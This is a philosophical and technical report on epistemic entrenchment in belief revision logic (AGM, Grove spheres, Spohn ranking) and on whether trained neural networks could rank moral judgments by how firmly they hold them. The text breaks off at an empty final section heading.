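# Epistemic Entrenchment in Neural Networks: Can a Model Without a Belief Set Hold Some Moral Judgments More Firmly Than Others?

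## What entrenchment means in the logic of belief revision

Epistemic entrenchment is a notion from the logic of belief revision, the branch of philosophical logic that studies how an agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The more entrenched a belief is, the more reluctantly the agent gives it up when it has to give up something. Developers of neural networks face a similar problem. When they update a model by training it further or editing it, they want some of its moral judgments to survive. For example, a customer-service model should learn a new returns policy without coming to approve of cruelty. Belief revision theory gives an exact account of which beliefs survive a change, but the account starts from a list of beliefs written as sentences, and a neural network stores numbers rather than such a list. Whether something in a network could still play the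 role of entrenchment is a question of interpretation, and most of the researchers whose methods bear on it never set out to model entrenchment.

### Belief sets and how they change

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the logical problem with a database of four facts: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together, they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four must be removed, but logic alone does not determine which.

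The standard framework for such cases is the AGM model, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, which is a set of sentences that already contains every sentence that follows logically from it. This property is called closure under logical consequence. Nobody's conscious beliefs have it, so the philosopher Isaac Levi, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, read a belief set as the sentences an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has ever thought of them. For example, someone who accepts that cruelty to any animal for fun is wrong is committed to believing that cruelty to hedgehogs for fun is wrong, even if she has never thought about hedgehogs. Gärdenfors points out that a sentence can belong to K without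 any justification or support.

A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion, written K + φ, adds a sentence φ with all its consequences and removes nothing, even if the result is a contradiction. Contraction, K ÷ φ, removes φ and adds nothing. Revision, K * φ, adds φ and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. Revision by φ is equivalent to contraction by its negation, ¬φ, followed by expansion by φ: K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ. Most of the difficulty is therefore in contraction, where deleting one sentence is rarely enough. If the remaining sentences still entail φ, closure restores φ.

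The usual guide is minimal change, the principle that a belief set should lose no more than new information requires. Applied literally, the principle gives bad results. Suppose the agent collects all the largest subsets of K that do not entail φ. If it keeps exactly one of them, a revision built on that contraction leaves it with an opinion on every question the language can express. If it keeps only what all of them share, a revision that contradicts an old belief leaves only the new sentence and its consequences. Alchourrón and colleagues instead have the agent select some of these subsets and keep what the selected ones have in common. The agent needs a standard of what is most worth keeping to make this selection, and an entrenchment ordering can supply one.

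### The five conditions

Gärdenfors and Makinson published the conditions on such an ordering in 1988. Write φ ≤ ψ for "ψ is at least as entrenched as φ", and φ < ψ for "ψ is strictly more entrenched than φ". The symbol ⊢ means "entails", and in front of a single sentence it marks a logical truth. The conditions are these:

1. Transitivity: if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ. Rankings chain together.
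2. Dominance: if φ ⊢ ψ, then φ ≤ ψ. A sentence is never more entrenched than something it entails.
3. Conjunctiveness: for any φ and ψ, either φ ≤ φ∧ψ or ψ ≤ φ∧ψ. A conjunction ("φ and ψ") is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts.
4. Minimality: if K is consistent, then φ lies outside K exactly when φ ≤ ψ for every ψ. Sentences the agent does not believe sit at the bottom, and nothing else does.
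5. Maximality: if ψ ≤ φ for every ψ, then ⊢ φ. Only logical truths sit at the top.

Three moral judgments illustrate the conditions. Let C be "cruelty to animals for fun is wrong", B "burning a cat for fun is wrong", and P "promises should be kept". B is an instance of C. We assume that burning a cat for fun is, by the meaning of the words, cruelty to an animal for fun, so C entails B.

Dominance then gives C ≤ B, which means the instance is at least as entrenched as the rule. An agent can give up C and keep B, perhaps because it now thinks that cruelty to insects does not matter but cruelty to cats still does. If it gives up B, it must also give up C, because C entails B. Giving up the rule alone is therefore the smaller change, even though people tend to think of principles as the firm part of a moral outlook.

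Another idea in the same literature is that an agent should give up single facts before natural laws, because laws explain more. This is compatible with the rule that a belief cannot be more entrenched than its consequences, since a law can still be more entrenched than facts it does not entail. In the swan case, the law about European swans may well be more entrenched than the claim that this bird came from Sweden, but not more than the claim that this bird is white if it is a European swan. Similarly, C may be far more entrenched than the belief that a particular boy burned a particular cat for fun, but it cannot be more entrenched than B.

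In *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza describe a program that filters web pages and stores a user's tastes as ranked sentences. In their example, the program has learned, with a rank of 0.785, that the user does not want pages about sculpture. It also stores the rule that sculpture is art. When feedback shows that the user does not want pages about art, the program stores this at rank 0.856, and the sentence about sculpture rises to 0.856 too. Dominance requires this rise because, given the rule, not wanting pages about art implies not wanting pages about sculpture.

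A conjunction entails each of its parts, so by dominance it is no more entrenched than either of them. By conjunctiveness it is also no less entrenched than the weaker part, so it is exactly as entrenched as that part. A moral code that joins all of an agent's moral judgments into one conjunction is therefore exactly as entrenched as the judgment the agent would give up most readily.

Entrenchment differs from probability in how it treats conjunctions. Two independent claims that are each 90 per cent probable have a conjunction that is only 81 per cent probable, whereas a conjunction is never less entrenched than its weaker part. Gärdenfors also explains that an agent may be fully certain of everything in its belief set K and still value some of those beliefs more for planning or reasoning. The distinction matters for language models because their raw output consists of probabilities. A high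 probability on an answer describes the model's current state, while entrenchment concerns how far the answer would survive a change.

The first three conditions together imply that any two sentences are comparable, so that either φ ≤ ψ or ψ ≤ φ. This is harder to accept when the sentences are moral ones. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, reports the objection that a ranking both transitive and total can misrepresent importance that varies with context. Moral importance plausibly varies in this way. A person might give up a rule about confidentiality before one about promises when a friend is ill, but do the reverse in a court case. Logicians have tried dropping comparability, but a contraction may then have more than one permissible result.

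The other feature is maximality, which means that only logical truths occupy the top rank. No moral judgment is a logical truth, so the agent can give up any moral judgment if the input requires it, though it gives up highly entrenched ones later than others. Making a belief immovable requires an addition to the AGM model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such addition, shielded contraction, in which the agent can remove only sentences on a list of retractable ones, and a request to remove any other sentence changes nothing. In Makinson's screened revision, a set of core beliefs is immune, and the agent rejects any input that contradicts them. A developer who says that a model must never come to approve of torture is asking for this kind of protection, which is stronger than entrenchment as Gärdenfors and Makinson defined it.

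Applying this machinery to morality is plausible because the AGM model grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms, including Alchourrón and Makinson's work on changes in legal codes. Later authors who applied the finished model to norms found that it needed extensive modification. For example, legislation can be retroactive, but the original model has no explicit representation of time.

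### From an ordering to a contraction

An ordering becomes useful through a rule that turns it into a contraction. Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule is:

ψ survives the contraction of K by φ if and only if ψ was in K and either φ < φ∨ψ or φ is a logical truth.

The second alternative is a limiting case, since nobody can remove a logical truth from a closed set. In all other cases, the result depends on how φ compares with the disjunction φ∨ψ ("φ or ψ").

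Suppose an agent accepts C, B and P, with C strictly less entrenched than P. New information leads the agent to conclude that C and P cannot both be right, so it must contract by their conjunction, C∧P. P survives if C∧P is strictly less entrenched than the disjunction (C∧P)∨P. This disjunction is logically equivalent to P, so the two entail each other and, by dominance, have the same rank. The conjunction C∧P has the same rank as C, its less entrenched part. Since C < P, the condition is met and the promise judgment P survives.

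The same test on C, the cruelty rule, gives (C∧P)∨C, which is equivalent to C. The rule would survive only if C∧P < C, but the two are equally entrenched, so the agent gives it up. For B, the cat verdict, the disjunction (C∧P)∨B is equivalent to B, because C∧P entails B, and so B survives only if C < B. Dominance guarantees only C ≤ B, so the logic permits either outcome. An agent for which the cat verdict is more entrenched than the cruelty rule will keep the verdict, while an agent for which they are equally entrenched will lose both.

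An agent's contractions also determine its entrenchment ordering. φ ≤ ψ holds exactly when φ does not survive contraction by φ∧ψ, or when both sentences are logical truths. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an ordering satisfying the five conditions and a contraction satisfying the full AGM postulates determine each other. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, accordingly describes entrenchment as "comparative retractability". Deriving the ordering from contractions is useful for studying a system that cannot report its own priorities, because an observer who can make the system choose between two judgments, often enough and in the right way, could in principle recover the ranking from its choices.

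### Worlds ordered by plausibility

Adam Grove's equivalent form of the theory makes the disjunction in the rule look less arbitrary. It ranks possible worlds, rather than sentences, by how plausible the agent finds them. A possible world is a complete and consistent set of answers to every question that can be expressed in the language, including moral questions. Rens (2015), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, quotes a version by Craig Boutilier that assigns each world a natural number, with 0 for the most plausible. The agent believes whatever holds in all the worlds at rank 0. After revising by φ, it believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where φ is true.

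Since C entails B, the three moral judgments allow six combinations. One possible ranking of them is the following.

| Rank | Cruelty rule (C) | Cat verdict (B) | Promise rule (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| 1 | fails | holds | holds |
| 2 | holds | holds | fails |
| 2 | fails | fails | holds |
| 3 | fails | holds | fails |
| 3 | fails | fails | fails |

The entrenchment of a sentence is the distance to the nearest world where it is false. C first fails at rank 1, while B and P first fail at rank 2. Dominance follows because C fails in every world where B fails, so the nearest failure of B cannot be closer than the nearest failure of C. To contract by φ, the agent adds the nearest worlds where φ is false to its candidate worlds. For C∧P, that means adding the world at rank 1, and B and P still hold in all the candidates, as before.

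Suppose the agent now gives up P alone. The nearest world without P is at rank 2, and cruelty is still wrong there, so the agent keeps C even though C is less entrenched than P. In terms of entrenchment, C survives because P∨C fails only at rank 3, which makes P < P∨C. Rott has studied a simpler rule that drops the disjunction and keeps ψ just when φ < ψ. Under that rule, an agent who gives up P must also give up the cruelty rule and the cat verdict, because neither is more entrenched than P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general form of this result highly implausible, because under it unrelated beliefs cannot survive one another's removal.

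The original rule also has an awkward consequence, known as recovery. If the agent removes a sentence and then puts it back, everything lost with it returns. Suppose the agent gives up the cat verdict, and the cruelty rule with it. Under the original rule, it still holds the conditional "if burning a cat for fun is wrong, then cruelty to animals for fun is wrong". If it later decides that burning a cat is wrong after all, but only because cats belong to people, it regains the whole rule about cruelty, even for animals that belong to no one, such as wild hedgehogs. Rott's simpler rule avoids this, given the ranking in the table. Rott proved that the two rules yield the same revisions, so they differ only when the agent removes a judgment and puts nothing in its place.

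Rott makes a more far-reaching objection, that AGM does not follow the two maxims its proponents cite most often. The first is minimal change. When two different revisions of a belief set by a sentence that contradicts it are both consistent and closed, neither one's set of added and removed sentences contains the other's, so by that standard every candidate is equally minimal. The second maxim is that the least entrenched belief is given up first. The table contains a counterexample, in which the agent revises by the negation of P. The old belief set contained C and, by closure, "if C then P". Together these entail P, so the agent must give up one of them. C has rank 1, while the conditional is more entrenched because it first fails at rank 2, in the world where C holds and P does not. Yet the revision takes the agent to that world, so the agent keeps C and gives up the conditional.

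A narrower version of the second maxim survives, and it is enough for present purposes. Rott notes that such reversals cannot happen when the conjunction of the two competing beliefs is exactly the sentence the agent is giving up. So if the agent learns only that C and P are not both right, it gives up the less entrenched of the two.

The ordering contains more information than the belief set. Booth, in *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, shows that entrenchment orderings correspond to plausibility rankings of worlds, and that the ordering alone determines the belief set, which consists of every sentence strictly more entrenched than a contradiction. But people with the same beliefs can have different orderings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal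 member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob holds the second because he thinks she will vote as her party does. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob no longer does. A list of their earlier opinions would have revealed this difference only if it included opinions about how a change in one matter would affect another.

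An ordering is also tied to one belief set, which leaves open what ordering the agent should have after a revision. The natural conservative policy is to change the old ordering as little as possible. The problem, as Rott describes it, is that new information then enters at the lowest level of belief and is the first to be given up in the next conflict. An agent with no opinions that learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, then that Fred is not a bird, ends up with no view on whether Fred is red. *From Doyle to AGM* lists other policies. Moderate revision ranks every world in which the new sentence holds as more plausible than every world in which it fails. Radical revision permanently rules out the worlds in which it fails, so the new belief can never be given up. Over many revisions, the choice of policy can affect an agent's final beliefs more than its initial ordering does.

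### What a neural network stores instead

Even work that connects belief revision with machine learning, such as *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), starts from an agent whose beliefs form a logical theory K. A neural network, by contrast, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one part of the calculation feeds into the next. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. A large model has billions of parameters, which stay the same from one question to the next. None of them is labelled "promises should be kept", and a single weight may contribute to answers about promises, cats and French grammar.

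Training sets the parameters. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on some examples, and compute its gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. They then move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, the simplest form of the update is θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), repeated many times. Sentences enter only as examples that affect L. The formula contains no term for entailment or importance, so nothing in it prevents a step that improves the network's answers about returned goods from also shifting its judgment about cruelty.

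Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data, usually far less than it was first trained on. Developers use it to adapt a general model to a task or tone. It is the closest counterpart to belief revision, with new examples in place of the new sentence, but the likeness is loose. In AGM, the agent fully accepts a single new sentence, and revision is defined so that the result is consistent. Fine-tuning instead supplies many examples, which the network may absorb only in part, and no step checks the result for consistency.

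Internal activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between a particular input and its output. Unlike parameters, they are recomputed for every input. One can picture the activations at a given stage as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers often look for a direction in that space that separates, say, harmful requests from harmless ones. Changing the parameters changes the activations that an input produces, so fine-tuning can disturb such a direction even if the fine-tuning data included nothing on the topic.

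We therefore need a convention for talking about a network's moral judgments. In this report, a moral judgment is a moral verdict that the network accepts across wordings, contexts and uses, so one answer to one prompt is not enough. This definition assumes little about what happens inside the network. It is compatible with the proposal that we could rank judgments by the smallest change to the network that would make it stop accepting them, and with doubt about whether networks have beliefs in any meaningful sense.

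### Four requirements for an analogue

The logic implies four requirements that something in a network would have to meet to be worth comparing with entrenchment. A candidate may meet some of them but not others.

1. It ranks contents. The ordering compares what sentences like C and P express. A score attached to a weight or to a direction among the activations ranks something else, and it becomes a ranking of judgments only with a further account of which judgment depends on which weight or direction, and how much.

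2. It respects logical relations and rewording. Logically equivalent sentences have the same rank, and AGM requires that contracting by one have the same result as contracting by the other. An instance ranks at least as high as its rule. If a network drops the verdict on cats after an update and goes on affirming the rule against cruelty, or if the verdict holds for "setting fire to a cat" and not for "burning a cat", then whatever protected the judgment was not working on its content.

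3. It settles which of two judgments yields when they conflict. A general resistance to change is not enough, since a network might resist every update equally and so have no priorities at all. The test is the one applied to C∧P: make the joint acceptance of two judgments impossible, without favouring either, and see which one goes. An ordering of the AGM kind also needs the results to fit together, so that if cruelty yields to promises and promises yield to honesty, cruelty yields to honesty.

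4. It covers cases not yet met. A belief set contains the consequences of its members whether or not anyone has drawn them, and the ordering ranks every sentence of the language. Computers need a finite version, as Lau and colleagues note of their filtering program, but the finite version they use comes with a rule for extending the ranks to sentences outside the stored list: an implied sentence takes the highest rank at which the stored sentences of that rank and above still entail it. The hedgehog has its place in the ordering before anyone asks about it.

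## The view that a network's behaviour already defines a belief set

A neural network may have a belief set even though it stores no sentences. On Levi's reading, a belief set consists of commitments, which need not be written down anywhere. A network's weights fix its answer to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. If one logical formula can describe all those answers, then the formula and its consequences form a belief set in the ordinary sense, and training, which alters the answers, is a kind of belief change. On this view, the network's behaviour already determines its beliefs, so nobody has to search for them inside it.

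### From a network to a formula

In *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, Aravanis (2025) develops this idea for a simple class of networks. Each network takes a fixed number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and produces a number that a threshold turns into a single 0 or 1. The weights can have any values. Such a network computes a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of inputs. Aravanis gives each input its own propositional variable, so that each combination of inputs becomes a possible world. The function then corresponds to a formula ψ that is true in exactly the worlds where the network outputs 1. The belief set is K = Cn(ψ), the set of all logical consequences of ψ. A network with several outputs has one belief set for each output.

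The restriction to 0s and 1s is milder than it looks, since computers store text and images as bits. The approach also extends beyond neural networks. *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, by Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, lists decision trees, random forests and binary neural networks among the systems for which researchers have built logical formulas or circuits with the same input-output behaviour.

Each weight update either changes the Boolean function the network computes or leaves it unchanged, so a training run yields a sequence of belief sets. In Aravanis's first example, a network with three inputs and a hidden layer of 100 units learns to answer 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1. The training data contain all eight possible combinations of inputs. The network's answers pass through four stages during training.

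| Stage | Inputs that receive the answer 1 | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | any logical truth | 50% |
| 2 | all except 000 | a ∨ b ∨ c | 62.5% |
| 3 | all except 000 and 001 | a ∨ b | 75% |
| 4 | 011, 101, 110 and 111 | (a∧b) ∨ (a∧c) ∨ (b∧c) | 100% |

At first the network answers 1 to every input, which is right for four of the eight, and the belief set contains only logical truths. The network then stops answering 1 to 000, and the belief set gains the sentence "a or b or c". When the network also stops answering 1 to 001, the belief set gains the stronger sentence "a or b". In the last step the network stops answering 1 to both 010 and 100, and the formula becomes the one the training labels describe.

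Each belief set in this sequence contains the one before it, so every step is an expansion in the terms of the AGM model. The sequence illustrates the mapping clearly, but the network never has to give up a belief, which is the situation for which logicians introduced entrenchment.

### What the two theorems establish

Aravanis proves two theorems about training. The first, from an earlier paper, covers any single update. If K₁ and K₂ are the belief sets before and after the update, then there are sentences φ₁ and φ₂ such that K₂ = (K₁ * φ₁) ÷ φ₂. The revision (*) and contraction (÷) are the "full-meet" operations, which treat all worlds outside the current belief set as equally plausible. They satisfy the AGM postulates, but they are the crude option described earlier, which keeps only what all the largest subsets share.

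The second theorem uses operations that obey stricter rules. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed rules for how the plausibility ordering may change from one revision to the next. For example, a revision by φ must preserve the relative order of the worlds where φ holds. Lexicographic revision, another name for the moderate revision described earlier, obeys these rules, and a similar kind of contraction obeys the corresponding rules for contraction. Aravanis proves that one revision function and one contraction function that obey their respective rules can reproduce a whole training run, step by step, provided that the run meets a condition.

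The condition applies to any three successive points in a training run. On every input where the middle network disagrees with the late one, the early network must also disagree with the late one. This means that no input's answer can change more than once during the run. If an answer went from 1 to 0 and back to 1, the early and late networks would agree on that input while the middle one differed from both. The "at least two" run meets the condition because four answers change once and the other four never change.

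Aravanis says the condition often holds in practice but is not guaranteed. The second piece of evidence is a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. It trained on 30 images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, and its accuracy rose over five stages from 43.33% to 96.67%. Aravanis reports that this run met the condition too. But the condition applies to all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so 30 images could disprove it but not prove it. The condition fails for any network that loses an answer during fine-tuning and recovers it after further training.

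Even where the condition holds, the theorems establish only limited conclusions about priorities among beliefs, because the proof of the second theorem builds φ₁ and φ₂ out of the functions they are supposed to connect. If some inputs receive a 1 both before and after the update, φ₁ describes those inputs, and φ₂ is false at exactly the inputs that have newly gained a 1. Revision by φ₁ cuts the old function down to the overlap, and contraction by φ₂ then adds the new inputs. If there is no overlap, φ₁ describes the new function. Nobody can write these sentences down until the update has happened. Aravanis suggests that they encode information from the training labels, but leaves the precise relation for further study. Without that relation, there is no way to predict from a batch of training examples which beliefs will survive it.

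The ordering contributes even less. The proof starts from an ordering in which all worlds outside K₁ are equally plausible, so all beliefs that are not logical truths first fail in the same layer of worlds and are equally entrenched. The cruelty rule, the cat verdict and the promise rule would all tie. The ordering acquires some structure during training, but the condition prevents that structure from affecting the result. An input that newly gains a 1 can never have had one before, so it still belongs to the original layer. All the worlds that a step needs to bring in are therefore tied, and the operation brings them all in without having to make the choices that an entrenchment ordering is meant to settle.

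Applying the construction to the four stages of the "at least two" example produces a final ordering with 010 and 100 nearest to the belief set, then 001, then 000. Of the three beliefs the network acquired, the most entrenched is then the first, that at least one input is 1, and the least entrenched is the last, that at least two are 1. This ordering describes a change that has already taken place, and does not predict which belief further training would dislodge first. It depends only on the sequence of functions, and two networks with very different weights can pass through the same four functions. Both would get the same ordering, even though the next training example might affect them quite differently.

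### Whether a classifier's answers are beliefs

It is also unclear whether the formula describes beliefs at all. In belief revision, the worlds compatible with a belief set are candidates for the one actual world, and learning narrows them down. Schwind and colleagues point out that the positive cases of a classifier (a system that sorts inputs into classes) are not alternatives to one another, since many loan applicants can be creditworthy at once. A classifier can also reject every applicant without inconsistency, whereas an agent whose beliefs rule out every world has contradicted itself.

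The difference affects how one should make changes. In their example, a bank's classifier approves applicants who have a high income, own their home and have no debts. A fourth feature, having repaid an earlier loan, makes no difference. Alice, an experienced employee, is sure that Bob should get a loan. He has a low income and no home, but he has no debts and has repaid a loan before. Suppose she enters Bob as a new positive case, along with a high-earning, debt-free homeowner who has also repaid a loan. The classifier already approves the second applicant, so the new information is compatible with the old formula, and AGM revision keeps only the cases that satisfy both. The classifier would still refuse Bob, and it would also begin to refuse high-earning, debt-free homeowners who had never repaid a loan.

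Schwind and colleagues therefore write new postulates for editing a classifier with positive examples that are certainly correct:

- The edited classifier must accept the examples.
- It must stay as it was if it accepted them already.
- The wording of the formulas must make no difference.
- Adding further examples that the edited classifier already accepts must not change the result.

These postulates do not determine which old answers survive an edit, much as the AGM postulates do not without an ordering. In the original version of the story, Alice enters Bob's profile and one shared by two former customers, who have low incomes and debts but own their homes and have repaid a loan. The old classifier approves 2 of the 16 possible profiles. One permissible edit adds only the two new profiles, for a total of 4. A second approves anyone with a high income, a home or no debts, which makes 14.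 A third approves anyone who has repaid a loan and either owns a home or has no debts, which makes 6. The third edit also turns away the high-earning, debt-free homeowner who has never repaid a loan, whom the bank used to approve. In the second and third edits, which answers change depends on the distance between applicants, measured as the number of features on which they differ.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis argue that the usual operations of belief change are unsuited to bringing a classifier into line with background knowledge while changing it as little as possible. They propose a different operation, which they call rectification. As Schwind and colleagues describe it, a rectified classifier answers exactly as before except on the cases that the new information covers. If developers rectified a network's approval of burning cats, it would go on approving of burning dogs. Schwind and colleagues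 consider rectification a poor fit for learning because it allows no generalisation.

A learning system can use an ordering to classify inputs if its designers build one in. *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, by Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, describes a classifier that ranks every possible input with a whole number, with lower numbers for inputs that are more plausible as positive cases. A positive example raises the plausibility of its own input most, and raises that of other inputs less the more features they differ in. A negative example has the opposite effect. A threshold, chosen to fit the training data, then separates positive from negative. With three features and the single positive example 111, the rank of each input is the number of features on which it differs from 111. The method draws on "improvement operators", a generalisation of belief revision in which an agent need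 not accept new information at once but does so after enough repetitions. This suits noisy data better than the AGM requirement that the agent accept all new information in full.

On 58 public datasets, this learner performed about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. It was slightly better than the other methods at finding positive cases, but less accurate overall than neural networks. It is relevant here because its ranking exists before the next example arrives, and the old ranking and the example together determine the new one. Aravanis's ordering lacks this property. The ranking is part of this learner's design, so its success is not evidence that gradient descent produces a similar ranking inside an ordinary neural network.

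A related result limits how firmly any such learner could hold its beliefs. In *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026) prove that a class of improvement operators converges to the truth if enough of the inputs are correct. A learner with this guarantee must be able to abandon any false belief, however early it was acquired. If it can do so because enough contrary inputs outweigh any belief, enough incorrect inputs could also dislodge a true one.

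### Why the mapping does not reach moral judgments in text

Aravanis's larger example has 100 variables, but a 1,000-word text encoded at 16 bits per word needs 16,000, and the number of possible worlds then has more than 4,800 digits. A short formula might still summarise a language model's answers to all such texts, but the mapping guarantees only that some formula exists and gives no practical way to find it.

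Even a complete formula would be about the wrong things, which is a more serious problem than scale. Its variables stand for bits of the input. Suppose the output is 1 when a language model agrees with the input text. "Cruelty to animals for fun is wrong" and "burning a cat for fun is wrong" are then different inputs, and so different worlds. Treating them as worlds loses the entailment from the first judgment to the second, because one world does not entail another. It also makes two wordings of the same judgment as separate as two unrelated judgments.

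The closure of the belief set also doesn't show that the model's moral judgments are coherent. A model that agrees with the cruelty rule and disagrees with the cat verdict still has a closed belief set on this mapping, because Cn closes any formula we give it. The set is also consistent, however muddled the model's morals are, because its sentences describe which texts receive agreement. The comparison with entrenchment is about morality only if we rank the judgments themselves.

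### Ranking judgments by their cost of rejection

One possible repair is to rank each judgment by the smallest change to the network that would make it stop accepting that judgment. None of the works above proposes this, and the derivation below is only an illustration.

Let θ₀ be the network's present parameters, and let Θ be the set of parameter settings that further training could reach, including θ₀ itself. Let d(θ) measure how far θ is from θ₀, for example as the length of the change in the weights. Let A(θ) be the set of judgments that the network accepts at θ, across wordings, contexts and uses. To reject a judgment here means only to stop accepting it, and not to accept its negation. The cost of rejection of φ is then:

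c(φ) = the smallest d(θ) among the settings θ in Θ where φ is not in A(θ)

If no reachable setting rejects φ, c(φ) is infinite. Computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of settings is finite and a smallest value exists whenever at least one reachable setting rejects φ. We can read φ ≤ ψ as c(φ) ≤ c(ψ). This relation is transitive and any two judgments are comparable, because the values of c are numbers.

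Dominance and conjunctiveness need an assumption: at every reachable setting, the set of accepted judgments is closed under logical consequence.

For dominance, suppose that φ entails ψ. At any setting where the network rejects ψ, it also rejects φ, since closure would make it accept ψ if it accepted φ. Every change that removes ψ therefore also removes φ, so the smallest change that removes φ is no larger than the smallest change that removes ψ, and c(φ) ≤ c(ψ).

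For conjunctiveness, take the nearest setting at which the network rejects "φ and ψ". It must also reject at least one of φ and ψ there, because if it accepted both, closure would give it the conjunction. The distance to the nearest setting that rejects that conjunct is therefore no greater than the distance to the nearest setting that rejects the conjunction. If no setting rejects the conjunction, the latter distance is infinite and the condition holds trivially.

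Minimality requires the sentences at the bottom of the ordering to be exactly those the agent does not believe. Half of this condition holds automatically, because the network needs no change to reject a judgment it does not already accept. The other half requires the change needed to reject any accepted judgment to be greater than zero, which depends on how change is measured. The length of the change in the weights meets this requirement because it is zero only when nothing changes. A measure that compares answers on a test set does not, because two settings of the weights can agree on the whole test set and differ on a judgment outside it. The change needed to reject that judgment would then measure zero, placing it at the bottom with the judgments the network does not accept.

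Maximality reserves the top rank for logical truths, which no setting can remove because a closed set always contains them. It also requires that, for every other judgment, there be some reachable setting at which the network rejects it. Whether this holds depends on Θ. Developers who allow unlimited retraining can presumably remove any moral judgment, but if they allow only small, closely checked updates, some judgments may be out of reach. A judgment against torture that no permitted update could remove would share the top rank with the logical truths, which violates maximality and amounts to shielded contraction.

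The closure assumption is strong. Suppose the smallest change that makes a network drop the verdict on burning cats has size 2 and leaves the rule against cruelty in place, while the smallest change that makes it drop the rule has size 5. The rule entails the verdict, so dominance requires that dropping the rule take no larger a change than dropping the verdict. This requirement fails because the network at distance 2 accepts the rule but not the verdict. A single incoherent setting nearby is therefore enough to break the ordering, even if the present network is entirely coherent.

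Conjunctiveness can fail in a similar way if we count a judgment as accepted when the network gives it a probability of at least 0.9. The conjunction of two independent judgments can be less probable than either one, so the network may accept both judgments but not their conjunction. The conjunction then has zero entrenchment even though both judgments have positive entrenchment.

One could try to avoid these failures by defining acceptance so that a network accepts everything its affirmed judgments entail. A network that affirmed the rule against cruelty would then accept the cat verdict, whatever its outputs about cats. Dominance would hold again, but the ordering would rank commitments that the network may not act on. And if the network affirmed both the rule and the claim that burning cats is fine, it would count as accepting every sentence, since a contradiction entails everything.

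The repair also gives up part of the view it was meant to save. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply all the weights and the constant that feed into such a unit by ten, and divide the weights that lead out of it by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but the sizes of the changes needed to alter its judgments do not. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore accept the same judgments and rank them differently, as Abe and Bob do in the steel subsidy example, so on this measure behaviour does not determine the ordering, though it may still determine the belief set.

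### Firmness in Spohn's ranking theory

The cost of rejection is closely related to the measure of firmness in the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory. A ranking function κ numbers the possible worlds from 0 upwards, as in the earlier table of six worlds, according to how surprising it would be to find oneself in each. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank among the worlds where it is true. An agent believes φ when the negation of φ has a rank above zero, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief. Goldszmidt and Pearl, in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, describe the agent as believing φ if κ(¬φ) is 1, believing it strongly if κ(¬φ) is 2, and believing it very strongly if κ(¬φ) is 3.

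The agent in that table therefore holds the cruelty rule with firmness 1, and the cat verdict and the promise rule with firmness 2.

If the closure assumption holds and the network's present judgments are consistent, the cost of rejection has exactly this form. Let the rank of a world be the size of the smallest change after which the network's judgments no longer rule that world out. The network rejects φ at a setting exactly when its judgments there allow some world in which φ is false. The cost of rejecting φ is therefore the rank of ¬φ, though it need not be a whole number.

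Ranking theory also has a rule for how firmness changes when the agent learns something. The rank of ψ given φ is κ(ψ|φ) = κ(ψ∧φ) − κ(φ). If the agent in the table learns that the cruelty rule is false, it then holds the cat verdict with firmness 2 − 1 = 1, because the nearest world where the rule and the verdict both fail has rank 2 and the nearest where the rule fails has rank 1. The promise rule keeps its firmness, 3 − 1 = 2, because the nearest world where the cruelty and promise rules both fail has rank 3. The cost of rejection has no such rule. After an update, one would have to measure all the costs again from the new parameters, and nothing in training makes the new costs match the results of the subtraction.

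Goldszmidt and Pearl also explain that each step up in rank stands for a drop of one order of magnitude in probability, where an order of magnitude can be as large as one likes. On this scale, belief is closed under conjunction, unlike belief defined by a threshold such as 0.9. The drawback is that many small doubts never add up to a large one. An agent who believes of each ticket in a big lottery that it will lose must also believe that they will all lose. Similarly, an agent with a thousand moral judgments must believe that all of them are correct, however likely it seems that there is a mistake somewhere.

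### Degrees of belief in trained language models

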